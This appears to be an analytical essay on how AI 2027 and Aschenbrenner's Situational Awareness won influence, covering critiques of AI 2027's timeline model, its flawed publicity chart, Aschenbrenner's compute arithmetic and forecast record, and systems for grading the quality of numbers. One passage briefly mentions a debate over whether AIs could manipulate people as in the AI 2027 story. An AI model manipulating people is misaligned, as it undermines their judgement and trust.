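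Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote one of the first major newspaper columns about the scenario, also available in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Kokotajlo and Lifland had invited him to their office the week before, and the column came out within a day of the launch, too soon for most outsiders to have checked the models. Roose called the work "rigorously researched science fiction". As evidence of the research, he mentioned that the group had spent nearly a year honing hundreds of predictions. He also wrote about Lifland's forecasting record, Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and the accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, but didn't mention the simulation or the supplements. He wasn't fully persuaded, because he doubted that an AI with superhuman coding skills would automatically pick up the other abilities it needed, but he thought this kind of forecasting was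 worth doing.

Roose also quoted Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI. Farhadi had reviewed AI 2027 and said it didn't seem "grounded in scientific evidence".

On the front page of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues quote a recommendation from Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists. He calls it a "scenario-type prediction" and says that nobody has a crystal ball, but that such work can help people notice important questions. He doesn't vouch for the date or the models, but his recommendation probably still gives the scenario some authority.

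In a May 2025 interview, the American vice president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on" (transcript in Metacast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). He almost certainly meant AI 2027, since Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo shortly before (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

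Vance said that AI worried him, mainly because of chatbots replacing human company and the collapse of cybersecurity. He expected truck drivers to keep their jobs and work better hours, whereas AI 2027 depicts AIs surpassing people at everything by the end of 2027. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The race with China is central to AI 2027, but Vance could easily have had this doubt about China already. He didn't mention any model, date or author's record.

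In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the story a work of fiction, but considered the timelines supplement thoughtful and thought it made a decent case that superhuman coders could arrive by 2027. He pointed out that only one of the supplement's three forecasts put the chance of this at 50% or higher, and that the story also requires many other things to happen. He also doubted the pace of AI progress and expected AI agents that help with research to remain at the demonstration stage for years, but by METR's estimate they were already speeding up Anthropic's work considerably in October 2026.

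These readers referred to different parts of the work:

| Reader | Models | Authors' records | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose | Mentioned a year of work on predictions, but no model | Yes | Yes |
| Farhadi | Said the forecast lacked scientific evidence | No | No |
| Bengio | No | No | Recommended it for raising questions |
| Vance | No | No | Didn't say |
| Marcus | Discussed the timelines supplement | Briefly | At length |

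Bengio and Vance said only a sentence or two about AI 2027, so they may have been impressed by the models without mentioning them.

Longer responses followed a similar pattern. A few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project summarised eleven reviews, videos and criticisms. Going by its descriptions, only Newman, Johnson and the host of AI Explained had clearly engaged with a supplement. The others mostly discussed events in the story. For example, the forecaster Nate Silver and the poker player Maria Konnikova debated whether AIs could manipulate people as well as they do in the story. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a mostly friendly response from a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, questioned the choice of a single leading company and the enthusiasm for humanoid robots. The AI Futures Project chose which responses to include, so this is not a representative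 sample.

Jan Kulveit, a sceptic, bet against the argument from Kokotajlo's record. He will pay the group $800 if, by April 2028, AI 2027 has proved as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, and will receive $100 if it has not. At those odds, the bet makes sense only if he is at least 89% sure that the new scenario will do worse.

Less specialised writers sometimes made the work sound more academic than it was. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post, introduces it as a "paper" by "a group of AI experts" and then retells the plot. No journal had published AI 2027, and its five authors included a student and the blogger Alexander.

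### A thriller that looks like science

Titotal suspected that AI 2027 owed its popularity to "seemingly-rigorous research" attached to a compelling story, and Marcus likewise wrote that its interactive graphs and many citations made it look like science. But Marcus thought its persuasiveness came mostly from narrative techniques rather than forecasting, and he identified several of them with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison. For instance, when the plot requires a much more capable AI, the scenario sometimes describes politicians being briefed about it instead of explaining how anyone built it.

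If Marcus is right, the scenario would have been almost as influential without its models, whereas titotal's explanation implies that it would have been much less influential. Neither offers evidence from readers.

Marcus also did his own calculation to show how unlikely the story was. He supposed that it depended on eight developments, each with a 5% chance, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. Multiplying the chances gave him about 4 in 100 billion. He called the 5% generous but gave no evidence for it. With a 50% chance for each development, the result would be about 0.4%, and with 80%, about 17%. The story is surely improbable, as any detailed story is, but his figure depends mostly on the 5% he assumed.

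A newsletter, *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54*, then reported that Marcus had "calculated" the result, without mentioning that he had assumed independence, so critics' numbers can evidently gain unearned authority too. The same newsletter accuses AI 2027 of using graphs and equations to create an unwarranted impression of rigour.

The AI Futures Project denies that it overclaimed. In its reply to titotal, it points out that the front page describes the scenario as "informed by" trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. It never claimed that these sources determined the story. It also compared its task to gaming out a war over Taiwan, which can prepare a military for events that it cannot predict. Partway through the story, AI 2027 says that the jump from automated engineering to AIs that surpass everyone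 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

These warnings are clear, but the war-game comparison and the warning about uncertainty are in boxes that readers have to open. The comparison also fits the story better than it fits the timelines model. A war game is useful if officials discover a problem they had overlooked, even if the war never happens, whereas the model's main output is a date. The authors said their goal was predictive accuracy, so they cannot defend the date as merely an exercise in preparation.

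The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, stands by the phrase "detailed research supporting these predictions", arguing that AGI forecasting research has to be judged by the standards of its field. It says people who know the field understand that such forecasts involve guesswork, but accepts that it could have explained this better to others. That concession matters because most of the audience came from outside the field. The project later added a disclaimer about intuitive judgement, but placed it with the timelines forecast, which few of those readers opened.

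### The publicity graph

One chart in AI 2027 caused a separate dispute. It appeared in a box explaining the forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027, and it showed METR's measured time horizons with a dotted curve that rose to tasks taking people years. Kokotajlo and Alexander shared versions of the chart when new AIs came out. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo wrote that new data seemed consistent with it, though it was "way too early to call".

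The simulation had not produced this curve, and titotal found several faults in the published versions:

- The caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%.
- The chart gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15.
- The authors had left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. They said that those horizons were too short to be meaningful, but they kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was 8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-3.
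- Alexander had posted a chart of 50% time horizons with a label for 80%, which he corrected after titotal told him.

The AI Futures Project describes the 15% as a crude way to account for AI's help with research, which the curve otherwise ignored. Lifland had planned to use an actual run of the model but ran out of time.

Titotal noticed that the curve did not match its caption either, which said that each doubling of the time horizon would take 15% less time than the last. The horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds but only a year to double again, a reduction of a third. Well after the critique, the AI Futures Project found a coding error that explains this kind of mismatch. The code shortened the time for each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. In base 2, the logarithm doubles from 4 to 8 when the horizon grows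 from 16 units to 256, and doubles again to 16 when the horizon reaches 65,536. The first step contains four doublings of the horizon and the second contains eight, yet the code allowed 15% less time for the second.

The group apologised for the error and published a revised chart that included real runs of the model. But it argued that the original chart had understated its case. The original curve was above the model's central path in 2025, so new AIs that landed on the curve were progressing faster than the model predicted. If the chart had shown the central path instead, the same data would have looked like stronger evidence that AGI was close.

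That is a fair point about the direction of the evidence, but nobody can test a model with a curve that the model didn't produce. Confusing the curve with the model's output could also make the forecast look worse than it was, since time horizons later kept up with the model's predictions but fell behind the chart's curve.

### Should anyone act on it?

Titotal advised people not to base life decisions on the forecast but to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and won't backfire badly if they turn out to be wrong. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, gives examples of people who had moved into AI safety careers, saved more, or put off children, doctorates and buying a house. It considers these sensible precautions for anyone who thinks AI may transform society within their lifetime, and argues that carrying on as normal is also a bet on how fast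 AI will progress, in this case slowly.

This argument is persuasive when the precaution is saving a little more money, but waiting a few years to have children may be a minor sacrifice at 25 and a major one at 40. The argument also makes the model less important than it first appears, because if a reasonable chance of transformative AI within a lifetime is enough to justify a precaution, nobody needs a simulation to tell whether it will arrive in 2027 or 2032.

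The reply's argument is stronger for careers in AI policy, where the date of AGI does matter. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might join the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade gaining expertise. A compromise between the two could turn out badly whichever forecast is right. The author concludes that even rough evidence about the date is valuable here, though overreacting in policy work may also do harm.

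Suppose a student is choosing between a policy job now and a long doctorate. She rates the job at 10 if superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027 and at 4 if they don't, and rates the doctorate at 2 and 8 in the same two cases. If p is the chance that they arrive by then, the job is better when 10p + 4(1 − p) is greater than 2p + 8(1 − p), so p must be above one third. The corrections to AI 2027's time-horizon model lowered Lifland's result from about 55% to about 30%. Her ratings favor the job at 55% and the doctorate at 30%, so relying on the uncorrected model would have led her to the wrong choice by her own standards. If she rated the job at 7 instead of 4 in the slower case, the threshold would be only about 11%, and the job would be better under both estimates. A flawed model can therefore be good enough for some decisions and not for others, and people have to work out their own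 threshold to know whether it is good enough for theirs.

In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz considers titotal's standard too strict for decisions that can't wait. He accepts that a model must reach a minimum quality to be useful, but thinks the AI 2027 model does. The scenario's arguments moved his forecast modestly earlier, though his median remained well after 2027.

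The AI Futures Project agrees that people should make plans that allow for uncertainty, but points out that "extreme uncertainty" can mean very different things. If AGI were equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving within a decade would be 1%, which most people could ignore. Someone who gives some weight to the forecasts of AI company staff would put the chance much higher. Without at least a rough probability, no one can work out from titotal's advice which futures a plan has to withstand.

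Part of this argument was about how much respect AI 2027 deserved. Mowshowitz objected to the word "bad" in titotal's title. He quoted Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, who defended the word because titotal wanted people to know that prestigious models did not deserve their prestige. Mowshowitz replied that a critique should aim to be helpful rather than to lower a project's status. But if people trust a model because of its prestige, it is useful to tell them the prestige is undeserved. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post said peer review normally comes before publication for good reason, since most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before the critics did.

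Titotal has also written a scenario about the dangers of mediocre AI, *Slopworld 2035*, but says it is not a forecast. The AI Futures Project praised it as the kind of alternative the group had hoped for. The two sides therefore agree that scenarios are useful, but disagree about when a writer may call one a forecast and support it with a model.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The launch post calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", and says that in this story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

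The new scenario still uses models, but they are less central to its argument. Its 15 supplements include a forecast of how fast AI would improve, an analysis of computing power and an economic growth explorer. Most of the others concern policy, such as how to verify a treaty or detect secret AI projects. Three supplements, including one on governing space, are under the heading "Speculative Analysis", a label that none of AI 2027's supplements had.

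The scenario also serves to test plans. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many plans turn out to be flawed when someone works out step by step what would happen if people carried them out. A story can expose such flaws even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive. The numbers still matter, since the downside of waiting until 2040 depends partly on how much people would gain or lose in the meantime. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, the plan still has economic growth roughly doubling every year.

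Journalists again used the language of research. Axios' *First look* (2026) attributed the new "essay" to "researchers" and described AI 2027 as a report, while Semafor called the AI Futures Project a research group. Semafor also reported criticism from people who want faster AI development, but they objected to the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, not to a curve or parameter. Tremlett's *AI 2040* (2026) opened a forum discussion, where one of the first people to reply questioned who such scenarios were for. It is hard to find a check of the new supplements as detailed as titotal's, so the earlier dispute over modelling has recurred only weakly to date.

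The argument from the authors' record reappears in a stronger form in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander calls the new scenario a wish list, but he recalls Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" and credits AI 2027 with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. This record is a good reason to take the group's next forecast of AI progress seriously, but a weaker reason to believe that China and the United States could enforce a treaty, because the group has not shown the same skill at predicting diplomacy.

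The front page of AI 2040 says that its authors "predicted" in AI 2027 that the race to build smarter AIs would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In 2025, they had presented that scenario less firmly, as one of many possible futures. Readers who see the new site first will therefore encounter the old story as a prediction, although the new one is plainly a recommendation.

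### What made it influential?

Everyone encountered the story, the supplements and the authors' names together, so we cannot tell from the public reaction how much each contributed to it. The scenario also had a professional website, a popular writer and a New York Times column at its launch. Prominent readers' statements are evidence of what they noticed, but people often don't know what persuaded them, and a list of supplements can reassure someone who never mentions it.

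Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had no simulation and at first reached far fewer people than AI 2027, but this is weak evidence that the simulation widened AI 2027's audience. He published the earlier scenario as a blog post more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when far fewer people were interested in AI. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that OpenAI hired him about a year after the post. If the post helped him get the job, it had impressed at least a few specialists without a simulation.

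Marcus is the only prominent reader above whose reactions to the story and a supplement can be compared. He gave the supplement some credit without thinking better of the story, which is the opposite of what critics of quantitative backing fear. But he is a professional sceptic who read the supplement closely, and those critics worry mainly about people who never open it.

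## Did Situational Awareness need a model to persuade?

Aschenbrenner had no simulation behind his essay series, yet he won over investors and reached officials. His main argument is a sum that readers can do on paper. If people trusted AI scenarios mainly because of their technical appendices, a series without them should have had much less influence.

### The sum

Situational Awareness sets out its arithmetic in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, with charts on logarithmic scales that show growth by a constant factor as a straight line. Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. At half an order of magnitude a year each, computing power and algorithms together add four orders over four years, a 10,000-fold increase. His best guess for the end of 2027 is higher, at about five orders, or 100,000-fold.

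| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Next four years, from the trends | Next four years, his range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 4 | 3 to 6 |

Aschenbrenner's best guess for algorithms is two orders of magnitude, so a total of five requires three from computing power. That would take a cluster costing over $100 billion, which he called plausible, while he thought two orders from computing power very likely. The fifth order matters because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was at least 4.5 orders, so four would not give another jump of that size. Aschenbrenner counts four years of progress, but counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 would give nearly five years and close most of the gap.

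Aschenbrenner then has to infer ability from effective compute. He expects another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to produce something like an expert with a doctorate, though he calls his comparison with schoolchildren highly imperfect. Researchers can estimate how much computing power a model used, but they have no unit for the difference in ability between a preschooler and a high-schooler.

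Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to quantify this step. On exams, GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. That implies a gain of 0.67 to 1 standard deviation per order, so Aschenbrenner's range of three to six orders would add two to six standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who starts at the average and gains two standard deviations is in the top 2%. With a gain of six, only about eight people alive would do better. We therefore can't tell from the trends alone whether to expect the equivalent of a good student or a genius.

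Aschenbrenner says that "unhobbling", his name for tools and other fixes, is the hardest contribution to AI progress to quantify, and he leaves it out of his main chart. Based on an experiment with the board game Hex, he estimates that letting a model use 10,000 times as much computing power while working on a problem might help as much as training it with about 1,000 times as much.

The series states few probabilities. At the start of the chapter, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which can't be given a Brier score because it isn't a numerical probability. By the end, he says we are on course for it. He also warns that the error bars are large and that progress could stall if developers run out of training data. In an addendum, he says the most likely year for AGI should be late this decade, but that readers can reasonably disagree about the median.

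### Who took it up, and why

Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 and discussed it that day on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had known him at OpenAI, recommended it on his blog as one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read, and said he could not imagine anyone in American national security reading it calmly. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Aschenbrenner at Stanford on 30 September. The event announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), reprinted Aschenbrenner's summary of the calculation.

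Fortune (2025) reported that founders and investors had shared the essays urgently, that policymakers and national security officials had circulated them, and that Ivanka Trump had praised them on social media. The article named no officials who had changed a policy because of them. The evidence that the essays influenced investors is much stronger. Aschenbrenner launched his fund alongside the series, with money from the founders of the payments company Stripe, among others, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that it later grew to $45 billion. In July 2026, *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind* (Pucker, 2026) described a personality cult around him on Wall Street.

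Some readers said they took Aschenbrenner seriously because of the trend lines. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, told Fortune that the series stood out because its author was willing to bet on exponential growth continuing. A writer for the business newsletter Every took up the subject because of one of the charts. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* finds the argument appealing because it is straightforward.

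Others credited Aschenbrenner himself or his timing. Graham Duncan, an experienced investor who put his own money into the fund, was struck by the combination of an insider's view and a bold strategy. An AI governance expert said Aschenbrenner had taken the common wisdom inside the leading companies and packaged it well. A former OpenAI researcher thought the timing was perfect even if the details were wrong. Fortune spoke to more than a dozen people who knew Aschenbrenner or moved in the same circles, so its sources are not a sample of ordinary readers.

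Once Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund had done well, people could trust him without considering his argument. When technology shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, a large fund reportedly kept its shares because an analyst said "Leopold says it's fine".

An endorsement and an argument can work together, as one commenter on Aaronson's blog described. The commenter had stopped reading Situational Awareness at the preface, put off by Aschenbrenner's claim that only a few hundred people, himself included, understood what was coming. The commenter, who had already accepted the trend lines, tried again because Aaronson respected Aschenbrenner, and found the first half very compelling.

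### Exams and straight lines

Another commenter objected that Aschenbrenner was reading too much into exam results. The commenter argued that when language models matched high-school students on high-school tests, this mostly showed how little of a student's ability such tests measure. The commenter also predicted that the models would never be useful for much beyond things like autocomplete. That prediction has failed badly, but the point about exams was right. The best evidence that AIs can do expert work came later, from their mathematical proofs and their contribution to AI research rather than from higher exam scores.

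A third commenter compared the extrapolation to the early promise that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter. People could understand reactors perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen in practice. Aaronson replied that nuclear weapons did transform world politics, as a few people had foreseen, and he blamed excessive caution for the failure of cheap nuclear power. Both examples are real, so we can't tell from the analogy which kind of technology AI is.

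Someone else asked how anyone could know that each further gain in intelligence would not require exponentially more resources. Aaronson said that nobody knew and that Aschenbrenner admitted this, but he thought the success of language models had shifted the burden of proof to people who saw no appreciable chance of danger soon. That success is a good reason to take AGI seriously, but it does not support a particular year for its arrival. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, likewise argued that the claim about 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

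Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the trend lines to stay straight for long. In his addendum, he argues that spending cannot keep growing so fast after the early 2030s, and that AGI might be a long way off if it has not arrived by then. His forecast therefore depends on the trends continuing far enough to reach AGI before spending growth slows, and the charts do not show how far that is.

### The record at the end of 2026

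Most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well. He expected AIs to master GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60% and experts in the relevant field about 80%. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that a Google model had reached 94.3% by May 2026.

Aschenbrenner also forecast about $500 billion of worldwide AI investment in 2026 and a training cluster drawing one gigawatt. According to figures in IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*, the five largest cloud companies alone were on course to spend about $800 billion on equipment and buildings that year, though not all of it on AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a 1.2-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Texas, due for completion in 2026. Aschenbrenner thought one company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026,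 but the leading AI company's annualised revenue was only about $65 billion in September. AI 2027's revenue forecast for September was too low.

One of Aschenbrenner's best predictions was about unhobbling, where his numbers were weakest. He suggested that models would improve enormously if they could think about a problem for much longer, and within months OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Dubach considers this real foresight. Reasoning models also make the main chart harder to grade, because much of the later progress came from training models to reason and not only from the larger base models the chart shows.

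Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been less accurate. He expected the US government to have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, backed by trillions of dollars and a coalition of democracies. When Dubach reviewed the forecasts in 2026, the leading companies were still private competitors, Congress had appropriated no such sum, and the government had loosened its controls on chip exports. In a separate two-year scorecard, partly written by AI, three of Aschenbrenner's predictions were rated on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one wrong, the prediction that openly released models would fade.

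The central claim, that AIs could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, still has a year to come true. METR's October report on Anthropic makes it look much more likely than it did in 2024, but research can get faster and still need people. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. He has since become more definite, saying in an investor letter dated 24 November 2026 that it will arrive in 2028 (reported by Dina, 2026, in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*).

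The fund's results are a poor test of these forecasts. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) reports that the fund gained 439% in 2026 before the summer crash, then lost 65% in the third quarter, leaving it up 88.5% for the year. The fund had borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of its own, so a fall in chip shares nearly ruined it without a comparable decline in AI's prospects. The earlier gains are equally weak evidence about AGI, since chip shares can rise because companies are building data centres, whatever those data centres eventually produce. Even after the loss, the new letter spread online, and The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treated it as a sign of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street disagree.

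### What the comparison with AI 2027 can show

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, both former OpenAI researchers, reached readers far outside the field, but only Kokotajlo's team published a simulation. It is hard to say who was more successful, because AI 2027 drew millions of viewers through a video while Aschenbrenner attracted billions of dollars. But the lack of a model clearly didn't hold Aschenbrenner back much, which counts against the idea that scenarios get their authority mainly from model appendices. It also weakens titotal's view that apparent rigour made AI 2027 popular. Marcus's explanation, storytelling, doesn't fit the central chapter of Situational Awareness well either, since that chapter is an argument rather than a story.

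The comparison involves only two works, which differ in several other ways:

- **Author.** Aschenbrenner had wealthy backers and put almost all his own money into the fund, his spokesperson told Fortune. Investors may have found that more convincing than any simulation, though it also meant he profited if others came to agree with him.
- **Timing.** His series came out ten months before AI 2027, so it may have made readers more willing to believe the later scenario.
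- **Audience.** He wrote with governments and investors in mind, and a fund manager may want a thesis to trade on where a forecaster wants a probability distribution.
- **Subject.** He offered readers a way to get rich and a reason to beat China. AI 2027 told them that everyone might die.

Any of these could have made up for the missing model. A simulation might therefore have made his series even more persuasive, or it might have given AI 2027 an advantage that its gloomier subject cancelled out. The comparison also can't show that numbers are unnecessary, because both works are full of charts. Testing that would require a similar work without numbers, by an equally well-connected author.

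### Are simple charts easier to check?

Parts of Aschenbrenner's argument are much easier to check than a simulation. A reader can see in a minute that half an order of magnitude a year plus another half a year makes four orders over four years, not five. Finding the interpolation error in AI 2027's code took both an outside critic and the modellers. Aschenbrenner's estimates of past computing power come from public figures by the research group Epoch AI, and several people have graded his forecasts without running any code. Grading the whole series is still slow, and the reading group behind AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* took two and a half months to get through it at a couple of pages a day.

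The step from computing power to ability in Situational Awareness is harder to check than its counterpart in AI 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs, but each gave a number, so anyone could calculate how the disagreement affected the forecast. Aschenbrenner instead put school ages beside his chart, so a reader who thinks GPT-4 was less capable than a smart high-schooler has no number to change and cannot work out how many years that would shift the forecast.

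The simplicity may also make the argument easier to believe. Readers who can do the sum themselves may feel they have verified the conclusion, when they have checked only the addition. They would be trusting their own understanding more than an expert's, unlike the readers whom Eriksson's equation impressed. No experiment seems to have compared these two kinds of trust using a real AI forecast. Researchers could give some readers Aschenbrenner's sum and others a simulation with the same median date, then ask both groups how likely AGI is by that date and which assumption they doubt most. The answers would show whether the sum makes readers more confident without making them better at finding the weak step.

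## Can labels for the quality of numbers keep trust in proportion?

Forecasters can spare readers much of the search for the weak step by marking next to each number how well supported it is. Environmental scientists, doctors, climate scientists and intelligence analysts all have systems for doing this. These systems separate how far off a number might be from how much anyone knows about it. AI 2027's timelines supplement gives a reason for most of its inputs and a range for many of them, but it doesn't grade how well supported any of them are.

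### Grading a number's origins

In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed one of the most detailed systems, designed for science that governments use to make policy. In *Science for the Post Normal Age* they describe the uneven quality of scientific facts as a well-kept secret. Their notation, NUSAP, is named after the five things it records about a quantity: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Scientists already report the first three when they write, for instance, "52 kilotonnes, plus or minus 15%". The assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable that figure is, and the pedigree is a graded account of how it came about. According to the *NUSAP* entry in the tool catalogue of PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the notation encourages criticism from lay readers as well as experts.

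The 52 kilotonnes are the fumes that paint gave off in the Netherlands in 1998. To find out how well founded the estimate was, van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, interviewed experts and scored each input from 0 to 4 on four criteria:

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
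| 4 | Exact measure | Many direct measurements | Best available | Checked against independent measurements of the same thing |
| 3 | Good fit | A few direct measurements | Reliable and widely accepted | Checked against independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, with limited agreement | Checked against measurements that are not independent |
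| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary | Weak or indirect check |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | No check |

The proxy score depends on how closely the quantity measured matches the quantity needed for the model. The volume of imported paint scored 3, 4, 4 and 2, which is 13 points out of 16, or a strength of about 0.8. The share of solvent in that paint, which was assumed, scored 1, 2, 1.5 and 0, a strength of about 0.3. Because this share also contributed heavily to the uncertainty in the total, the team named it the most problematic input, which readers could not have learned from the plus or minus 15%.

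### Three inputs from AI 2027

The next table scores three inputs of AI 2027's original time-horizon method on the same criteria. The scores are only illustrative. Neither METR nor the modellers assigned them, and another reader could reasonably set any of them a point higher or lower.

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's measured doubling time of 7 months | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
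| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| A superhuman coder needs a 10-year horizon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

METR calculated its doubling time from direct measurements, but these covered only a few AIs and unusually tidy tasks. METR also compared its trend with one from SWE-bench Verified, where the doubling time was only 2.5 months. Such a comparison counts toward the validation score even when the results disagree.

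Lifland and Jurkovic supported the 10% figure with an intuition about people, who seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They said it was unclear whether the same holds for AIs. They did not derive the figure from anything, and nobody had run a backcast.

Lifland's reasoning for the 10-year horizon is more explicit. He first guessed six months, then multiplied by 20, partly because outsiders had taken 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. That ratio was measured, but on short tasks, and he noted that familiarity with the code would matter less on long ones. The figure gets a point for method because a critic can follow the steps.

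A weak number does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. Van der Sluijs and colleagues tested for this in an energy model by varying each of its 300 inputs between half and one and a half times its usual value. On AI 2027's superexponential curve, varying the required horizon this way moves the date by little more than a month, but varying the 10% moves it by almost two years. The 10% has both a very poor pedigree and a large effect, so it is the input that most needs a warning beside it.

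This would not have shown up in the original simulation. In the paint study, the team judged an input's importance by how much it contributed to the spread of the results. Without a range, the 10% contributed nothing to the spread, so it would have looked unimportant even though its pedigree score would have been just as low.

The Dutch team also graded assumptions that are not numbers, such as the choice of one climate model over another. Its experts considered whether most of their peers would have made the same assumption, how many alternatives there were, and whether more time or money would have changed the choice. The superexponential curve would score poorly on the number of alternatives, since titotal drew several other curves that fitted METR's data.

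### Equal ranges, unequal grounds

An error bar reveals little about a number's pedigree, as two estimates from AI 2027's second forecasting method show. FutureSearch estimated that making a superhuman coder cheap and fast enough would take 13.5 months, with a range of 4.5 to 36. Lifland estimated that learning to handle several connected projects at once would take 1.4 months, with a range of 0.5 to 4. In both cases the top of the range is eight times the bottom.

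FutureSearch began with measurements of how fast AI prices fall. If the price of a given ability drops fiftyfold a year, a thirtyfold cut takes about 10.5 months. If prices drop only tenfold a year and the AI must become both 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster, it takes about three years, which is the top of the range. These prices are for existing AIs on existing tests, so they are an imperfect proxy, but anyone with better price data can redo the calculation.

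Lifland called his figure a "best guess" that an AI with the earlier skills would already have most of what it needed. For the next gap in the list, specialised knowledge of AI development, Lifland and Jurkovic give his reason for a slightly higher figure as "Feels a little harder than parallel projects." A simulation draws random values from a range like this the same way it does from one based on prices.

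A number with a better pedigree can still be wrong. Lifland also used price data for his own estimate of the cost and speed gap, and got 6.9 months. In December 2025 he found a mistake in his reasoning. Correcting it would have given about 8 months using one set of data and 23 using another. He could find the mistake because there was a calculation to check, which an estimate based only on intuition doesn't provide.

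### Likelihood and confidence

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which is doubt about a number, from indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the evidence behind it. Someone who flips a fair coin and covers it can give heads a 50% chance and be confident in that figure. If a trickster supplied the coin, 50% may still be the best estimate, but it deserves less confidence because the coin could have two heads.

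The IPCC has a scale for each kind of uncertainty. Its likelihood scale turns probabilities into fixed phrases. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, and a finding ranks higher on it when the evidence is better and experts agree more. NATO has a similar likelihood scale for intelligence reports, but Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, shows that the same word can cover different ranges:

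| Phrase | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (NATO: highly likely) | 90–100% | Over 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 60–90% |
| About as likely as not (NATO: even chance) | 33–66% | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–40% |

In the United States, the National Intelligence Council recommends that analysts also rate their confidence as high, medium or low, based on the scope and quality of their information. Medicine has a four-step scale called GRADE, which runs from very low to high quality. A review of one type of cancer immunotherapy, for example, estimated that it cut the risk of dying by 6%, with a range from a 17% cut to a 6% increase. The review rated the evidence as high quality, so a reader can trust the range even though the benefit is uncertain.

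AI 2027 could have used both of the IPCC's scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence. Corrections to Lifland's time-horizon method lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30%, or from "about as likely as not" to "unlikely" in the IPCC's terms. Adding "low confidence" to the original likelihood phrase would have warned readers that the estimate might change this much, which the phrase alone would not have done.

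### What readers make of the words

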